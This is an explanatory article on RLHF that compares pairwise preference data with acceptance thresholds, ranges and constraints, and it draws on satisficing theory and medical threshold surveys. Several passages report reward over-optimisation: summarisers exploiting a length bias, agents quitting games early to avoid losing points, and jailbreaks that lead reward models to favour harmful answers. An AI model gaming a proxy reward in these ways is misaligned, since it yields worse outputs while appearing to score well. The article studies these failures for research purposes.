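# Eliciting acceptable outcome ranges from people instead of pairwise preferences

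## How human judgements become training signals

Developers often train AI systems on human judgements. Usually, a person sees two outputs, such as two answers to the same question, and picks the better one, and many thousands of these picks guide the training. Developers can also ask people where an outcome stops being acceptable, what range of outcomes would be good enough, or what must never happen. These answers provide different information and lead to different training objectives.

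Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such judgements to shape a system's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. In a video game the points can serve as the reward, but most useful tasks have no built-in score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A programmer can write a rough reward formula for either task from a robot's sensor readings, but the robot may then score well without doing what anyone wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects similar cases, including agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

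RLHF replaces the hand-written formula with people's judgements of what the system did. It became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in 2022. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), it is now one of several training stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers, then use RLHF, and also train the model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. AI models also supply some of the judgements, but outsiders do not know what share.

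### The training pipeline

The method's present form goes back to experiments by Christiano and colleagues. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. The person could pick one, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them. A neural network learned to predict these choices by assigning a number to each moment of behaviour, and the researchers trained the robot to increase the total. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made in less than an hour, without anyone having written a formula for a backflip.

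Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the same idea to text, and their procedure shows the steps clearly:

1. They took posts from the website Reddit, gathered several summaries of each, and paid people to pick the better of two. The dataset they released holds 64,832 such comparisons.
2. They trained a *reward model*, which is a model trained on human judgements to give each output a number. Theirs was a language model with an added final layer that produces a single score.
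3. They used reinforcement learning to train the summarising model to write summaries with higher scores.

In the third step, the reward model does all the scoring, so a limited number of human judgements can guide a long training run. Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the score. The penalty grew as the summariser's choice of words moved away from what it would have written before this stage. It is usually called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty helps to keep the summariser from producing text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, for which the model's scores may be worthless.

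People preferred summaries from a fairly small model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

A person's answer in the first step is a choice, and the reward model has to produce a number. The bridge between them is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers one output to the other:

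P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here a and b are the two outputs, r(a) and r(b) are the rewards the model gives them, and P is the probability that a person picks a. The exponential function, exp, raises e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets.

Suppose a and b are summaries of the same report, with 90 and 60 words respectively. If both have the same reward, the difference is zero, exp(0) is 1, and P is one half. If a's reward is one point higher, P rises to about 73%. At two points it is 88%, and at four points 98%. Christiano and colleagues compared this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other.

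Developers fit the reward model by using the formula in reverse, inferring rewards from the recorded picks. For each comparison, they compute the probability that the current model gave to the person's choice, and take the negative logarithm of that probability as the error. If the model gave one summary 73%, the error is 0.31 if the person chose that summary and 1.31 if they chose the other. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average error, which makes the recorded picks more probable under the model. Confident wrong predictions produce the largest errors, so they move the model furthest.

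The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every reward leaves every probability unchanged. Rewards of 1.2 and 0.2 could therefore belong to two excellent summaries or two useless ones, and no point on the scale marks where a summary becomes acceptable.

The formula also assumes that people sometimes pick the output with the lower reward, and that they do so less often as the gap in rewards widens. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) includes a noise level that divides the difference in rewards, so more noise brings every choice closer to a coin toss. Christiano and colleagues made a cruder correction, assuming a constant 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people occasionally make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

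### Proxies and over-optimisation

A reward model is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. It is trained on a limited number of judgements, so some of its scores are wrong, and training a system to raise the score can exploit those errors. *Over-optimisation* means raising a proxy so far that the results get worse by the standard of what people want. Aouad and colleagues define it as the regime in which a higher proxy reward brings a strictly lower true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) places it under Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, where a model memorises its examples and then fails on new ones. An over-optimised system scores higher on new outputs as well as old, but the score doesn't fully match what people want.

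Suppose people prefer 90-word summaries to 60-word ones, and 120-word summaries to 90-word ones. A reward model can fit both preferences with the rule "longer is better", and a summariser trained on that rule may end up writing 400 words.

Stiennon and colleagues ran into a mild version of this. Their summariser learned to write longer summaries, and once they corrected for length its advantage over the human-written ones shrank by about five percentage points, though it still won roughly 65% of the time. They also had people improve summaries with small edits, then checked how often the reward model gave the improved version the higher score. Where the improvement made the summary shorter, their larger reward model favoured it only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for human judges. So the bias towards length was partly the reward model's own, and not simply a faithful copy of what people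 liked. (When the researchers pushed training much harder, the scores of an earlier reward model ended up running opposite to people's judgements.)

### Why comparisons became standard

Instead of comparing outputs, people can give each one an *absolute rating*, a score for that output on its own. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Stiennon and colleagues made the same choice and cited earlier work in support.

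The 2017 work offers less experimental support for comparisons than their later popularity might suggest. Christiano and colleagues tested comparisons against scores. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, but neither kind of answer was consistently better on the Atari games. All the answers in that test came from a computer program that knew the true reward and made no errors. The result is therefore evidence about how easily a neural network learns from each kind of signal. The researchers suspected that the robots' rewards varied too much in size for a network to predict them directly. The test doesn't show whether people are more consistent when they compare than when they rate.

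Comparisons are still the dominant method. Lambert describes training on relative judgements as common practice, with ratings often kept only as extra information about the data. Some developers let people record how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but train only on which answer they preferred.

### Other questions about the same summary

In the summarisation experiment, Stiennon and colleagues chose the acceptable lengths themselves, without using the comparisons. They kept only posts whose human-written summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and defined the task as writing the best possible summary in fewer than 48. They acknowledged that a target length is implicitly part of the task, and that how to balance brevity and coverage is an arbitrary decision. They could also have asked the people who would read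 the summaries which lengths were acceptable.

Take a person who wants short summaries of long reports. There are at least five ways to ask this reader what a good summary is:

| Kind of judgement | Question | The reader's answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Pairwise comparison*: which of two outcomes is better | Is 90 words better than 60? | Yes |
| *Absolute rating*: a score for one outcome on its own | How good is this 90-word summary, from 1 to 7? | 5 |
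| *Threshold*: the point on a scale where the answer changes from acceptable to unacceptable | How short is too short? | Anything under 80 words |
| *Acceptance range*: all the values between a lower and an upper threshold, each of which the person would accept | What lengths are acceptable? | 80 to 150 words |
| *Constraint*: a limit that the system must respect whatever else it gains by breaking it | What must it never leave out? | A safety warning, if the report contains one |

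A developer cannot work out a reader's acceptable range from a pairwise preference, or the preference from the range. A reader could prefer 90 words to 60 whether the shortest acceptable length was 50 words or 80. If it was 80, the reader could still choose between 40 words and 60, but would be happy with neither. The range also doesn't show which length a reader who accepts both 100 and 140 words may prefer.

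A summary without the safety warning is rejected under the constraint, whatever the other answers are. A rating, by contrast, lets a merit in one place make up for a fault in another, so a beautifully written summary without the warning might still earn a 5.

Developers seldom ask for thresholds or ranges. In an overview of the field, Kaufmann and colleagues list ten types of feedback, including comparisons, rankings, numerical scores, corrections and plain-language comments. The closest to a threshold is binary critique, in which a person judges a single piece of behaviour good or bad. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a parallel complaint in philosophy, arguing in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the standard theory of rational choice does not specify which preferences are acceptable.

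### Where "good enough" comes from

The idea of choosing an acceptable outcome instead of the best one has a long history in economics. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American social scientist Herbert Simon criticized the model in which a person ranks every possible outcome and picks the top one. He saw no evidence that people do this when a choice is at all complex. He proposed a simpler model, in which an outcome has a value of 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it is not. The chooser first looks for a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory, then for an action whose possible results all fall inside that set. This way of choosing is called *satisficing*.

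Simon's example was a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Psychologists call the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory the aspiration level. Simon anticipated the objection that any sensible seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even though both may be very satisfactory. One of his replies was that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller needs a rule for accepting or refusing each one. Another was that if each further dollar matters much less than the one before, a value of 1 or 0 is a tolerable approximation to what the seller feels.

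Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) reviewed more than sixty years of research in *Satisficing* and found that how well satisficing works depends on the situation. It usually does worse than calculating the best choice when the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, but it can do better than more complex strategies when nobody can list the outcomes in advance or the best choice is too hard to compute. They also stress Simon's refinement of setting a separate acceptable level for each attribute, such as the price, size and location of a house, without adding them up into one overall value. These levels can change during the search, so a buyer who finds nothing acceptable may settle for a smaller house.

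A seller's aspiration level is a single lower threshold, since a seller would accept any higher price. Summary length has an upper threshold as well. Lambert explains reinforcement learning to beginners using a reward with two limits, in which a thermostat earns 1 point when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. This reward uses Simon's values of 1 and 0 as a training signal.

Asking people for a range is not necessarily better than asking them for a comparison. A reader who accepts summaries of 80 to 150 words today might say 60 to 120 next week, or might have been influenced by a number in the question. Developers need to consider both which kinds of answer they can trust and which kinds make a safer objective. A summariser that earns its full reward anywhere between 80 and 150 words gains nothing by writing 400, but it could still pad a summary within that range.

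## What pairwise comparisons reveal and what they leave out

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gaps between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward does not change its predictions. If three summaries of a report have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the formula predicts that readers will choose each summary over the one ranked below it 73% of the time. It predicts the same choices if the rewards are 102, 101 and 100. A developer therefore cannot learn from these comparisons, however many they collect, whether all three summaries are acceptable or none is.

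*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, points out that the added constant can also differ from one prompt to the next. A summary with a reward of 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a summary of a different report with a reward of 1. The size of the gaps also depends on the assumption that the formula correctly links gaps to choice percentages. Without that assumption, comparisons give only the order of the outputs, according to *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026).

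The missing zero point matters only when a system can do something other than pick the best item on a list, such as admit that it has no good summary or pass the job to a person. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) describes the problem for systems that write several answers and show the one with the highest reward. On a hard prompt, every answer may be unacceptable, and the system then shows the least bad one.

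Pairwise comparisons can miss changes in whether people find either option acceptable. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and can pick either answer, call a tie, or vote that both are bad. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. In the fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

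### How much better

A comparison also leaves out how much better the winner is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved that this gap can lead training to the wrong model. (Ordinal data give only an order, while cardinal data also give the size of the differences.)

Whitfill and Slocum consider a developer who has preferences between single answers and can also rank any two whole models. The model rankings obey the standard axioms of expected utility theory, such as transitivity (if the developer prefers A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C). Under these axioms, the value of a model is a sum of the expected rewards of its answers across all prompts. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only comparisons between two answers to the same prompt can pick the developer's favourite model for every possible preference and every set of available models,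 even if the comparisons are error-free and unlimited in number.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. The first model gives the better answer to prompt 1, and the second gives the better answer to prompt 2. Two developers agree on both comparisons, but one cares more about prompt 1 and the other about prompt 2, so they prefer different models while producing identical data. An algorithm given only that data must make the same choice for both developers, which will be the wrong choice for one of them.

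Whitfill and Slocum use three prompts to illustrate how pairwise comparisons leave out the size of an improvement. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100 units. Model B has slightly better style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but Model A is better overall, by 100 units to 0.4.

The theorem rules out an algorithm that always succeeds, but it does not establish how often real ones fail. If one of the available models gave the best answer to every prompt, comparisons would be enough to find it, but training does seem to involve trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average error fell, but the error on 27% of the examples was larger at the end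 than at the start.

The Bradley–Terry formula infers how strongly people prefer an answer from how often they pick it. Nearly everyone will pick an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and nearly everyone will pick correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so the formula treats these improvements as equally large. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any given pair, so they don't show what percentage of people prefer each answer.

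### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy comes from experimental economics. They asked people for the most they would pay to get the better of two answers instead of the worse. Training then fits the reward difference between the two answers to that amount. Given enough accurate valuations, this method does find the developer's favourite model if the value of an extra dollar stays constant.

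Five people gave more than 25,000 such judgements, which reportedly took 6–10% longer than plain comparisons. No money changed hands. In some cases the researchers replaced dollars with a reference improvement worth 1 unit and asked people to value other improvements relative to it.

The researchers then compared ordinary DPO with a version trained on the payments:

- In the most direct test, they blended two models that differed on only three prompts, so that people could say which whole model they preferred. Training on payments favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for ordinary DPO. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, and training on payments was right in 92% of those.
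- In a simulation, an existing reward model played the part of the person. Training on the exact reward differences produced a 50% higher average reward than training on the winners alone. This is a best case, since real people cannot state their preferences so exactly.
- With the real payment data and a full training run, the two methods picked the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When the researchers gave more weight to comparisons with larger payments, the new method led by 56.7% to 52.8%. It did worse on differences of style, at 55.6% against 66.7%.

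The last result fits the theory, because the new method traded some minor improvements for larger ones. But the advantage with real data was modest, and it came from a small group of labellers making hypothetical payments.

The amount people would pay to replace one output with another also doesn't determine the zero point, above which an output is worth having. A reader might pay $5 to replace a terrible summary with a bad one and still want neither. Whitfill and Slocum prove that adding a constant to every reward for a prompt, which shifts the zero point, doesn't change the ranking of whole models.

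### When people disagree

When people disagree, the Bradley–Terry fit has to merge their answers into one set of rewards, using a rule that few developers choose deliberately. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted rewards rank outputs by a voting rule called the *Borda count*. Here an output's Borda count is the average probability that a person prefers it to another output from the pool.

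Suppose 60% of readers rank a bulleted summary first, a short paragraph second and a long paragraph third. The other 40% rank the short paragraph first, the long one second and the bullets last.

| Summary | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Bullets | 60% and 60% | 60% |
| Short paragraph | 40% and 100% | 70% |
| Long paragraph | 40% and 0% | 20% |

The fit gives the short paragraph the highest reward, although most readers prefer the bullets to either alternative. Without the long paragraph, the bullets would beat the short paragraph 60% to 40%. So including an output that is nobody's first choice can change which of the others gets the highest reward.

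The comparisons omit facts needed to judge whether this is a bad result. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Borda rule as favouring compromises over outputs that divide people. The short paragraph is a sensible choice if 40% of readers find bullets unusable, but if they find bullets only slightly worse, the majority has lost out for little reason.

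Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which a minority loses much more than the majority gains. Most users of a college admissions chatbot come from high-income families, and these users prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including this information inconveniences each high-income student by 1 unit and benefits each low-income student by 20. If 80% of users have high incomes, including it produces an average benefit of 3.2 units per student, yet 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons like these. Halpern and colleagues discuss how much welfare can be lost this way in the worst case, a quantity known as *distortion*.

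The same merging happens when people apply different criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which raters picked the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the more harmless one in others. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of the jailbreaks, but a model trained on both kinds did so for 25.1%. In effect, an answer's helpfulness could make up for its harm. The researchers reduced the rate to 13.4% by estimating a spread of possible rewards for each answer and using the low end.

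The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and that every output can receive any reward independently of the others. In practice, a reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that when rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can rank one output above another that everybody prefers. The rule also changes when developers reduce several people's answers to a majority vote before training, as they often do. According to Halpern and colleagues, this ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win, so the bullets come first.

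### When people miss the difference

The fitted ranking can be wrong even if everyone has the same values and most people answer every comparison correctly. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) starts from the fact that some differences are harder to notice than others. In its model, attention multiplies the effect of the reward difference on the choice, and a separate term covers habits such as favouring a familiar format.

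Xing's example again has three outputs, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. B and C might be two versions of the same summary that differ in one sentence, so C's mistake stands out. A might have a different structure, which makes it hard to compare with either. With one set of attention levels that fits Xing's example, people would choose as follows:

| Pair | True reward gap | Attention | Share who pick the better output |
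|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

The majority picks the better option in every pair, but the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A. The fit's ranking follows the Borda count, or average win rate, which is 60% for A and 64% for B. B's average is higher because its easy win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

Collecting more comparisons would only confirm the same percentages. Xing proves that, without further assumptions, any set of rewards can explain those percentages, given suitable levels of attention and habit. An even split is equally ambiguous because the two outputs may be about equally good, or one may have a serious flaw that people overlooked. The second possibility is more worrying for safety because people tend to misjudge fluent answers with subtle errors.

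Checking whether the gaps between options add up can partly detect this problem. If a single set of rewards lies behind people's choices, the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. In the table, those two smaller gaps are 0.4 and 2, so the gap between A and C should be 2.4, but the choices between A and C imply only 0.4. Xing looked for such mismatches in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena and found more than chance would explain (p = 0.008). The mismatches were small, and uneven attention is only one possible cause, since pooling votes from different people and prompts can also produce them.

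### What comparisons do well, and what can be added

A large advantage of pairwise comparisons is that they need no shared scale. A 5 out of 7 from one reader may mean the same as a 3 from another, yet both can agree that 90 words is better than 60. Whitfill and Slocum had to rescale each person's payments before combining them. The Arena votes also suggest that comparisons are fairly stable over time. Chen and colleagues found that even the same voters became harsher about unchanged models, but the ranking of those models did not change. They think a person choosing between two answers side by side does not need to hold a standard in mind, so a shifting standard has little effect on the choice.

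Developers can also collect more than a bare choice, most simply by allowing ties. Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow ties in 1967 and again in 1970, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts both versions to DPO. The evidence is mixed on whether a tie means that two outputs are about equally good. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that ties on Chatbot Arena are more common between closely matched models, with a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the margin of victory. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found almost no link between ties and how close two models were in overall rating, but found that ties were about a third more likely on very easy questions and on highly objective ones. The two studies measured closeness differently, which may explain part of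 the conflict. Even when a tie does mean equal quality, it doesn't supply a zero point, because both outputs could be useless.

Strength of preference is another possible addition, and developers may not have to ask for it. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers it from signals such as how quickly a person answers, since faster answers often indicate stronger preferences. Because some people are simply faster than others, the method can compare times within one person's answers. In simulations, it matched the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit with 61–83% of the data. Xing found support for the idea in an experiment where 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging a bar's angle is much simpler than judging a summary, so response times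 may be less informative for summaries.

Rho and Lee supply the zero point by letting people reject every answer on offer. Their model gives rejection a reward of 0, so a positive reward means a typical person would rather have the answer than nothing. When only one summary is on offer, people accept it 73% of the time if its reward is 1 and 27% of the time if its reward is −1. The rewards of 2, 1 and 0 from the start of this section would no longer be interchangeable with 102, 101 and 100.

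A reward model with a known zero point still makes errors. Rho and Lee tested their method on completing film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier in place of human judges. When the system wrote one completion for each of 1,000 prompts, the reward model wrongly approved 104 bad ones. When it wrote 32 per prompt and kept the highest-scoring, the number rose to 210, because selecting for high scores also selects for completions that the model overrates. Rho and Lee reduced the number to 63 by raising the reward required for approval as the number of attempts grew, which slightly lowered average quality.

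The zero point can also move, as the growing share of "both are bad" votes suggests. Chen and colleagues found that the drift was similar across models, so they could estimate it from one set of unchanged models and subtract it from the verdicts on another set. This cut the average rise from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19. A fixed reference can therefore keep verdicts from different months comparable, but someone still has to say which outputs are acceptable. If a reader picks a summary that is only just good enough, every later comparison with it tests whether another summary meets that threshold.

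## Asking for the point where an outcome becomes acceptable

A threshold question asks where on a scale an outcome stops being acceptable. If a reader says that a summary under 80 words is too short, a developer can check any summary against that limit by counting its words. An absolute rating uses the reader's own subjective scale, so a developer who wants to turn ratings into a threshold also has to ask which score counts as a pass.

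People do not always know their thresholds. Few patients could say offhand what risk of death they would accept for a better treatment, so medical researchers often use the threshold technique, which finds the threshold through a series of choices.

### The threshold technique

The procedure works as follows, according to van Overbeeke, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *Patient Preferences to Assess Value IN Gene Therapies*, who planned to use it in a survey of people with haemophilia, a bleeding disorder:

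1. The researchers describe two treatments. One is the reference, usually the patient's current care. The other is the target, which is better in some ways but riskier or less certain in others.
2. The patient picks one.
3. If the patient picks the target, the researchers make one of its features worse, for example by raising a risk. If the patient picks the reference, they make that feature of the target better. Everything else stays the same.
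4. They repeat the question until the patient's choice switches. The threshold lies between the last level the patient accepted and the first one they refused.

The feature that varies can be a risk or a benefit. *Using the threshold technique to elicit patient preferences* (Hauber and Coulter, 2019) reviewed 43 studies. Most estimated the smallest benefit that would make a treatment worthwhile, and over half estimated the largest risk that patients would accept.

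Suppose a new treatment relieves a patient's symptoms better than the current one, but adds a risk of serious side effects. The researchers believe the patient's threshold is somewhere between 0% and 32%, and they always offer the midpoint of the span that remains:

| Question | Added risk | Patient's choice | The threshold lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | New treatment | 16% and 32% |
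| 2 | 24% | Current treatment | 16% and 24% |
| 3 | 20% | New treatment | 20% and 24% |

Each answer rules out half of the remaining span, because a patient who accepts a 16% risk would also accept any smaller one. If the starting span has width S, its width after k questions is S / 2^k. Here, three questions narrow a span of 32 percentage points to 32 / 8, or 4 points, and two more would narrow it to 1 point.

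The formula assumes that the threshold is inside the starting span and that the patient makes no mistakes. If the patient answers the first question wrongly, every later question falls in the wrong half of the span, and the patient can't correct the mistake. The first level offered may also influence the answer. In practice, surveys often stop after three questions and take their levels from clinical evidence. Van Overbeeke and colleagues used seven possible levels, as three rounds of halving require: one for the first question, two for the second and four for the third.

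They chose the threshold technique partly because haemophilia is rare. They estimated that it needs about 20 participants, while a *discrete-choice experiment* typically needs more than 100. In a discrete-choice experiment, people choose between treatments that differ in several features at once, and a statistical model estimates how much each feature matters. The threshold technique produces a separate interval for each person, so it depends less on pooling people's answers.

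### Two medical applications

*Different diseases, different needs* (Corazolla, Eskes et al., 2024) used the technique to study gene therapy for three lysosomal storage disorders, a group of inherited diseases. Of the 85 surveys received, 15 came from people with Gaucher disease, 62 from people with Fabry disease, and 8 from parents of children with severe mucopolysaccharidosis type III (MPS III). Patients with Gaucher disease can expect a nearly normal lifespan with existing drugs, whereas MPS III has no approved treatment and damages children's cognitive development.

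The researchers compared a single course of gene therapy with each patient's current situation. They varied the risk of mild side effects, the risk of severe ones, the chance of needing extra medication and the chance that the therapy would work in the long term. For each feature, they started from their best estimate and asked up to three questions to place each person in one of six ranges. For example, someone who would choose gene therapy with a 5% risk of severe side effects but refuse it with a 10% risk has a threshold between 5% and 10%.

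| Group | Chose gene therapy at every risk of mild side effects | Accepted more than the estimated real risk of severe side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Gaucher disease | 13% | 7% |
| Fabry disease, women | 39% | 32% |
| Fabry disease, men | 71% | 75% |
| MPS III, parents | 75% | 63% |

People with worse prospects tended to accept more risk. (The last figure for the MPS III parents understates this, because the researchers estimated a higher real risk for that disease.) But the groups were small, with only eight surveys in the last row, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The sample was also too small to calculate an average threshold for each disease.

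Many people kept their current treatment at every risk level, including 80% of the Gaucher patients when the risk was of mild side effects. These choices show only that such a patient's threshold, if they have one, is below the lowest risk offered. The researchers also asked people in the lowest and highest ranges to state their limit directly. In the Gaucher group, 42% of those who answered said they would accept no risk of mild side effects. Some may have rejected gene therapy for reasons unrelated to side effects.

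A threshold survey has also influenced a decision by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medical regulator. In August 2017 the FDA allowed patients to use a haemodialysis machine, which cleans the blood when the kidneys fail, at home without a partner present. The documents the FDA (2017) released with the decision include the manufacturer's survey of 142 patients. The patients chose between dialysis in a centre, with an estimated 16% risk of death, and dialysis at home alone, with a risk that varied. When the risks were equal, 95% chose home. The share fell to 85% at a 20% risk, 68% at 25%, 50% at 30% and 39% at 35%.

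These figures show a regulator what share of patients would accept any given risk, and half would accept one nearly twice as high as the centre's. The patients were not typical, however. All had already experienced home dialysis, and only 13.5% of those invited gave usable answers. The survey also asked about needles coming loose and causing serious injury. If this happened in 11% of treatments, 56% of patients would still choose to be at home alone, and 19% would do so even if it happened in every treatment. That 19% probably didn't mean this literally, and may have been expressing support for home dialysis in general while ignoring the number in the question.

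FDA's *Patient Preference Information (PPI) in Medical Device Decision Making* nevertheless states that the survey informed the agency's decision. According to MDIC, a medical device consortium whose framework the manufacturer had followed, this was the first clearance of its type to draw on quantitative data about patients' preferences.

### A threshold as a comparison with a fixed standard

Patients in these surveys make pairwise choices between treatments, and the researchers infer the threshold from where the choice changes, so patients do not have to say that a risk is "acceptable". The method differs from a typical preference dataset mainly in that one option stays the same while the other varies along a single scale, rather than both changing from one question to the next.

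Suppose s is the fixed reference and x is the outcome that varies. The threshold is the value of x at which a person is equally likely to pick either one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this means their rewards are equal, so r(x) = r(s). If the reference has a reward of 0, every acceptable outcome has a positive reward. Rho and Lee's method of letting people reject every answer is a special case, with "no answer" as the reference.

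So a threshold also depends on the alternative. The parents of children with MPS III were comparing gene therapy with no treatment, which may explain why they accepted such high risks. A reader may accept a 60-word summary if the alternative is nothing, but prefer the full report if it is available. A developer who asks for a threshold should therefore say what happens if the output fails. If the alternative later improves, the old threshold may be too lenient.

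A direct question such as "How short is too short?" leaves readers to imagine their own reference, which may differ between readers and may change over time for the same reader.

If thresholds and comparisons measure the same thing, the two methods should give similar answers. Sutphin, Wallace and Reed (2026), in *Means Can Be Deceiving*, tested this by giving 249 people both a threshold exercise and a discrete-choice experiment. Both measured how much extra risk of death over five years people would accept for a device that reduced their chance of needing another procedure on their arteries. The average was 13.8 percentage points in the threshold exercise and 13.0 in the choice experiment, but for 48% of people the two estimates differed by more than 2 points. Either method would therefore suit a regulator who needs an average, but a developer who wants to set a separate limit for each user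 has less reason to trust either one.

Comparisons can also sort a whole list into acceptable and unacceptable options. *Improved Metric Distortion via Threshold Approvals* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2023) describes how to do this when the threshold is relative to a person's favourite option, such as "at least half as good". If the person has already ranked the options, the researcher can find the cut-off by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about four questions for 16 options. However, for each question the person must judge whether the favourite is better by more than a given factor, which is harder than judging which of two options is better.

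### Why separate thresholds may not hold together

The threshold technique varies one feature at a time, but most real choices involve several. *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)* (Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez, 2022) shows how this can mislead. The most that a patient will accept of one risk is the level at which its expected harm cancels the treatment's benefit, assuming that no other risk has changed. If the limit for a second risk is calculated in the same way, its expected harm also equals the whole benefit, so a patient who faced both risks at their limits would need twice the benefit to break even.

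Their alternative counts the benefit only once. With two risks, p₁ and p₂, a treatment is acceptable if:

harm₁(p₁) + harm₂(p₂) ≤ benefit

The simultaneous maximum acceptable risk threshold (SMART) is the set of combinations for which the two sides are equal. For two risks, it is a line rather than a single number.

In their first example, each percentage point of either risk does 0.5 units of harm. If a treatment has a benefit of 5 units, the patient would accept either risk alone up to 10%. If both risks are present and equal, the limit is 5% each. At 7% each, both risks are below their separate limits, but together they do 7 units of harm, which is more than the benefit. Half of the combinations that respect both separate limits are unacceptable.

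The answer also depends on whether the first few points of risk hurt more than later ones. Fairchild and colleagues give weights for three cases, from which the limits for the same 5-unit benefit follow:

| How harm grows with risk | Limit for one risk alone | Limit for each of two equal risks |
|---|---|---|
| Every point does equal harm | 10% | 5% |
| The first points do the most harm | 4.5% | 1.9% |
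| The last points do the most harm | 11.9% | 8% |

A simple rule such as "halve both limits" works only in the first case. It would be too lenient in the second and too strict in the third.

Fairchild and colleagues also applied the method to a survey of 419 people about heart failure devices. To move up one level from the second-worst of four levels of physical functioning, respondents would accept either 2.0 extra percentage points of risk of death within 30 days or 3.7 extra points of risk of severe bleeding. They would not accept a device that added both risks in full.

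The calculation used a discrete-choice experiment, which shows how people trade one risk against another. Fairchild and colleagues point out that the threshold technique tests risks one at a time and does not show whether people would accept several together. In the haemodialysis survey, for example, half the patients would accept a 30% risk of death, and more than half would accept needle injuries in 11% of treatments, but the survey does not establish how many would accept both.

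The same problem arises with summaries. A reader might accept an 80-word summary that includes every important point, or a 120-word summary that misses one, but not an 80-word summary that misses one. A system that learns the limits on length and missing points separately could produce the summary the reader would reject. Separate limits are safe only if the reader would accept any combination within them, as Simon's model of separate aspiration levels assumes. A developer can check this easily by asking the reader about the worst combination the limits allow.

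### Combining many people's thresholds

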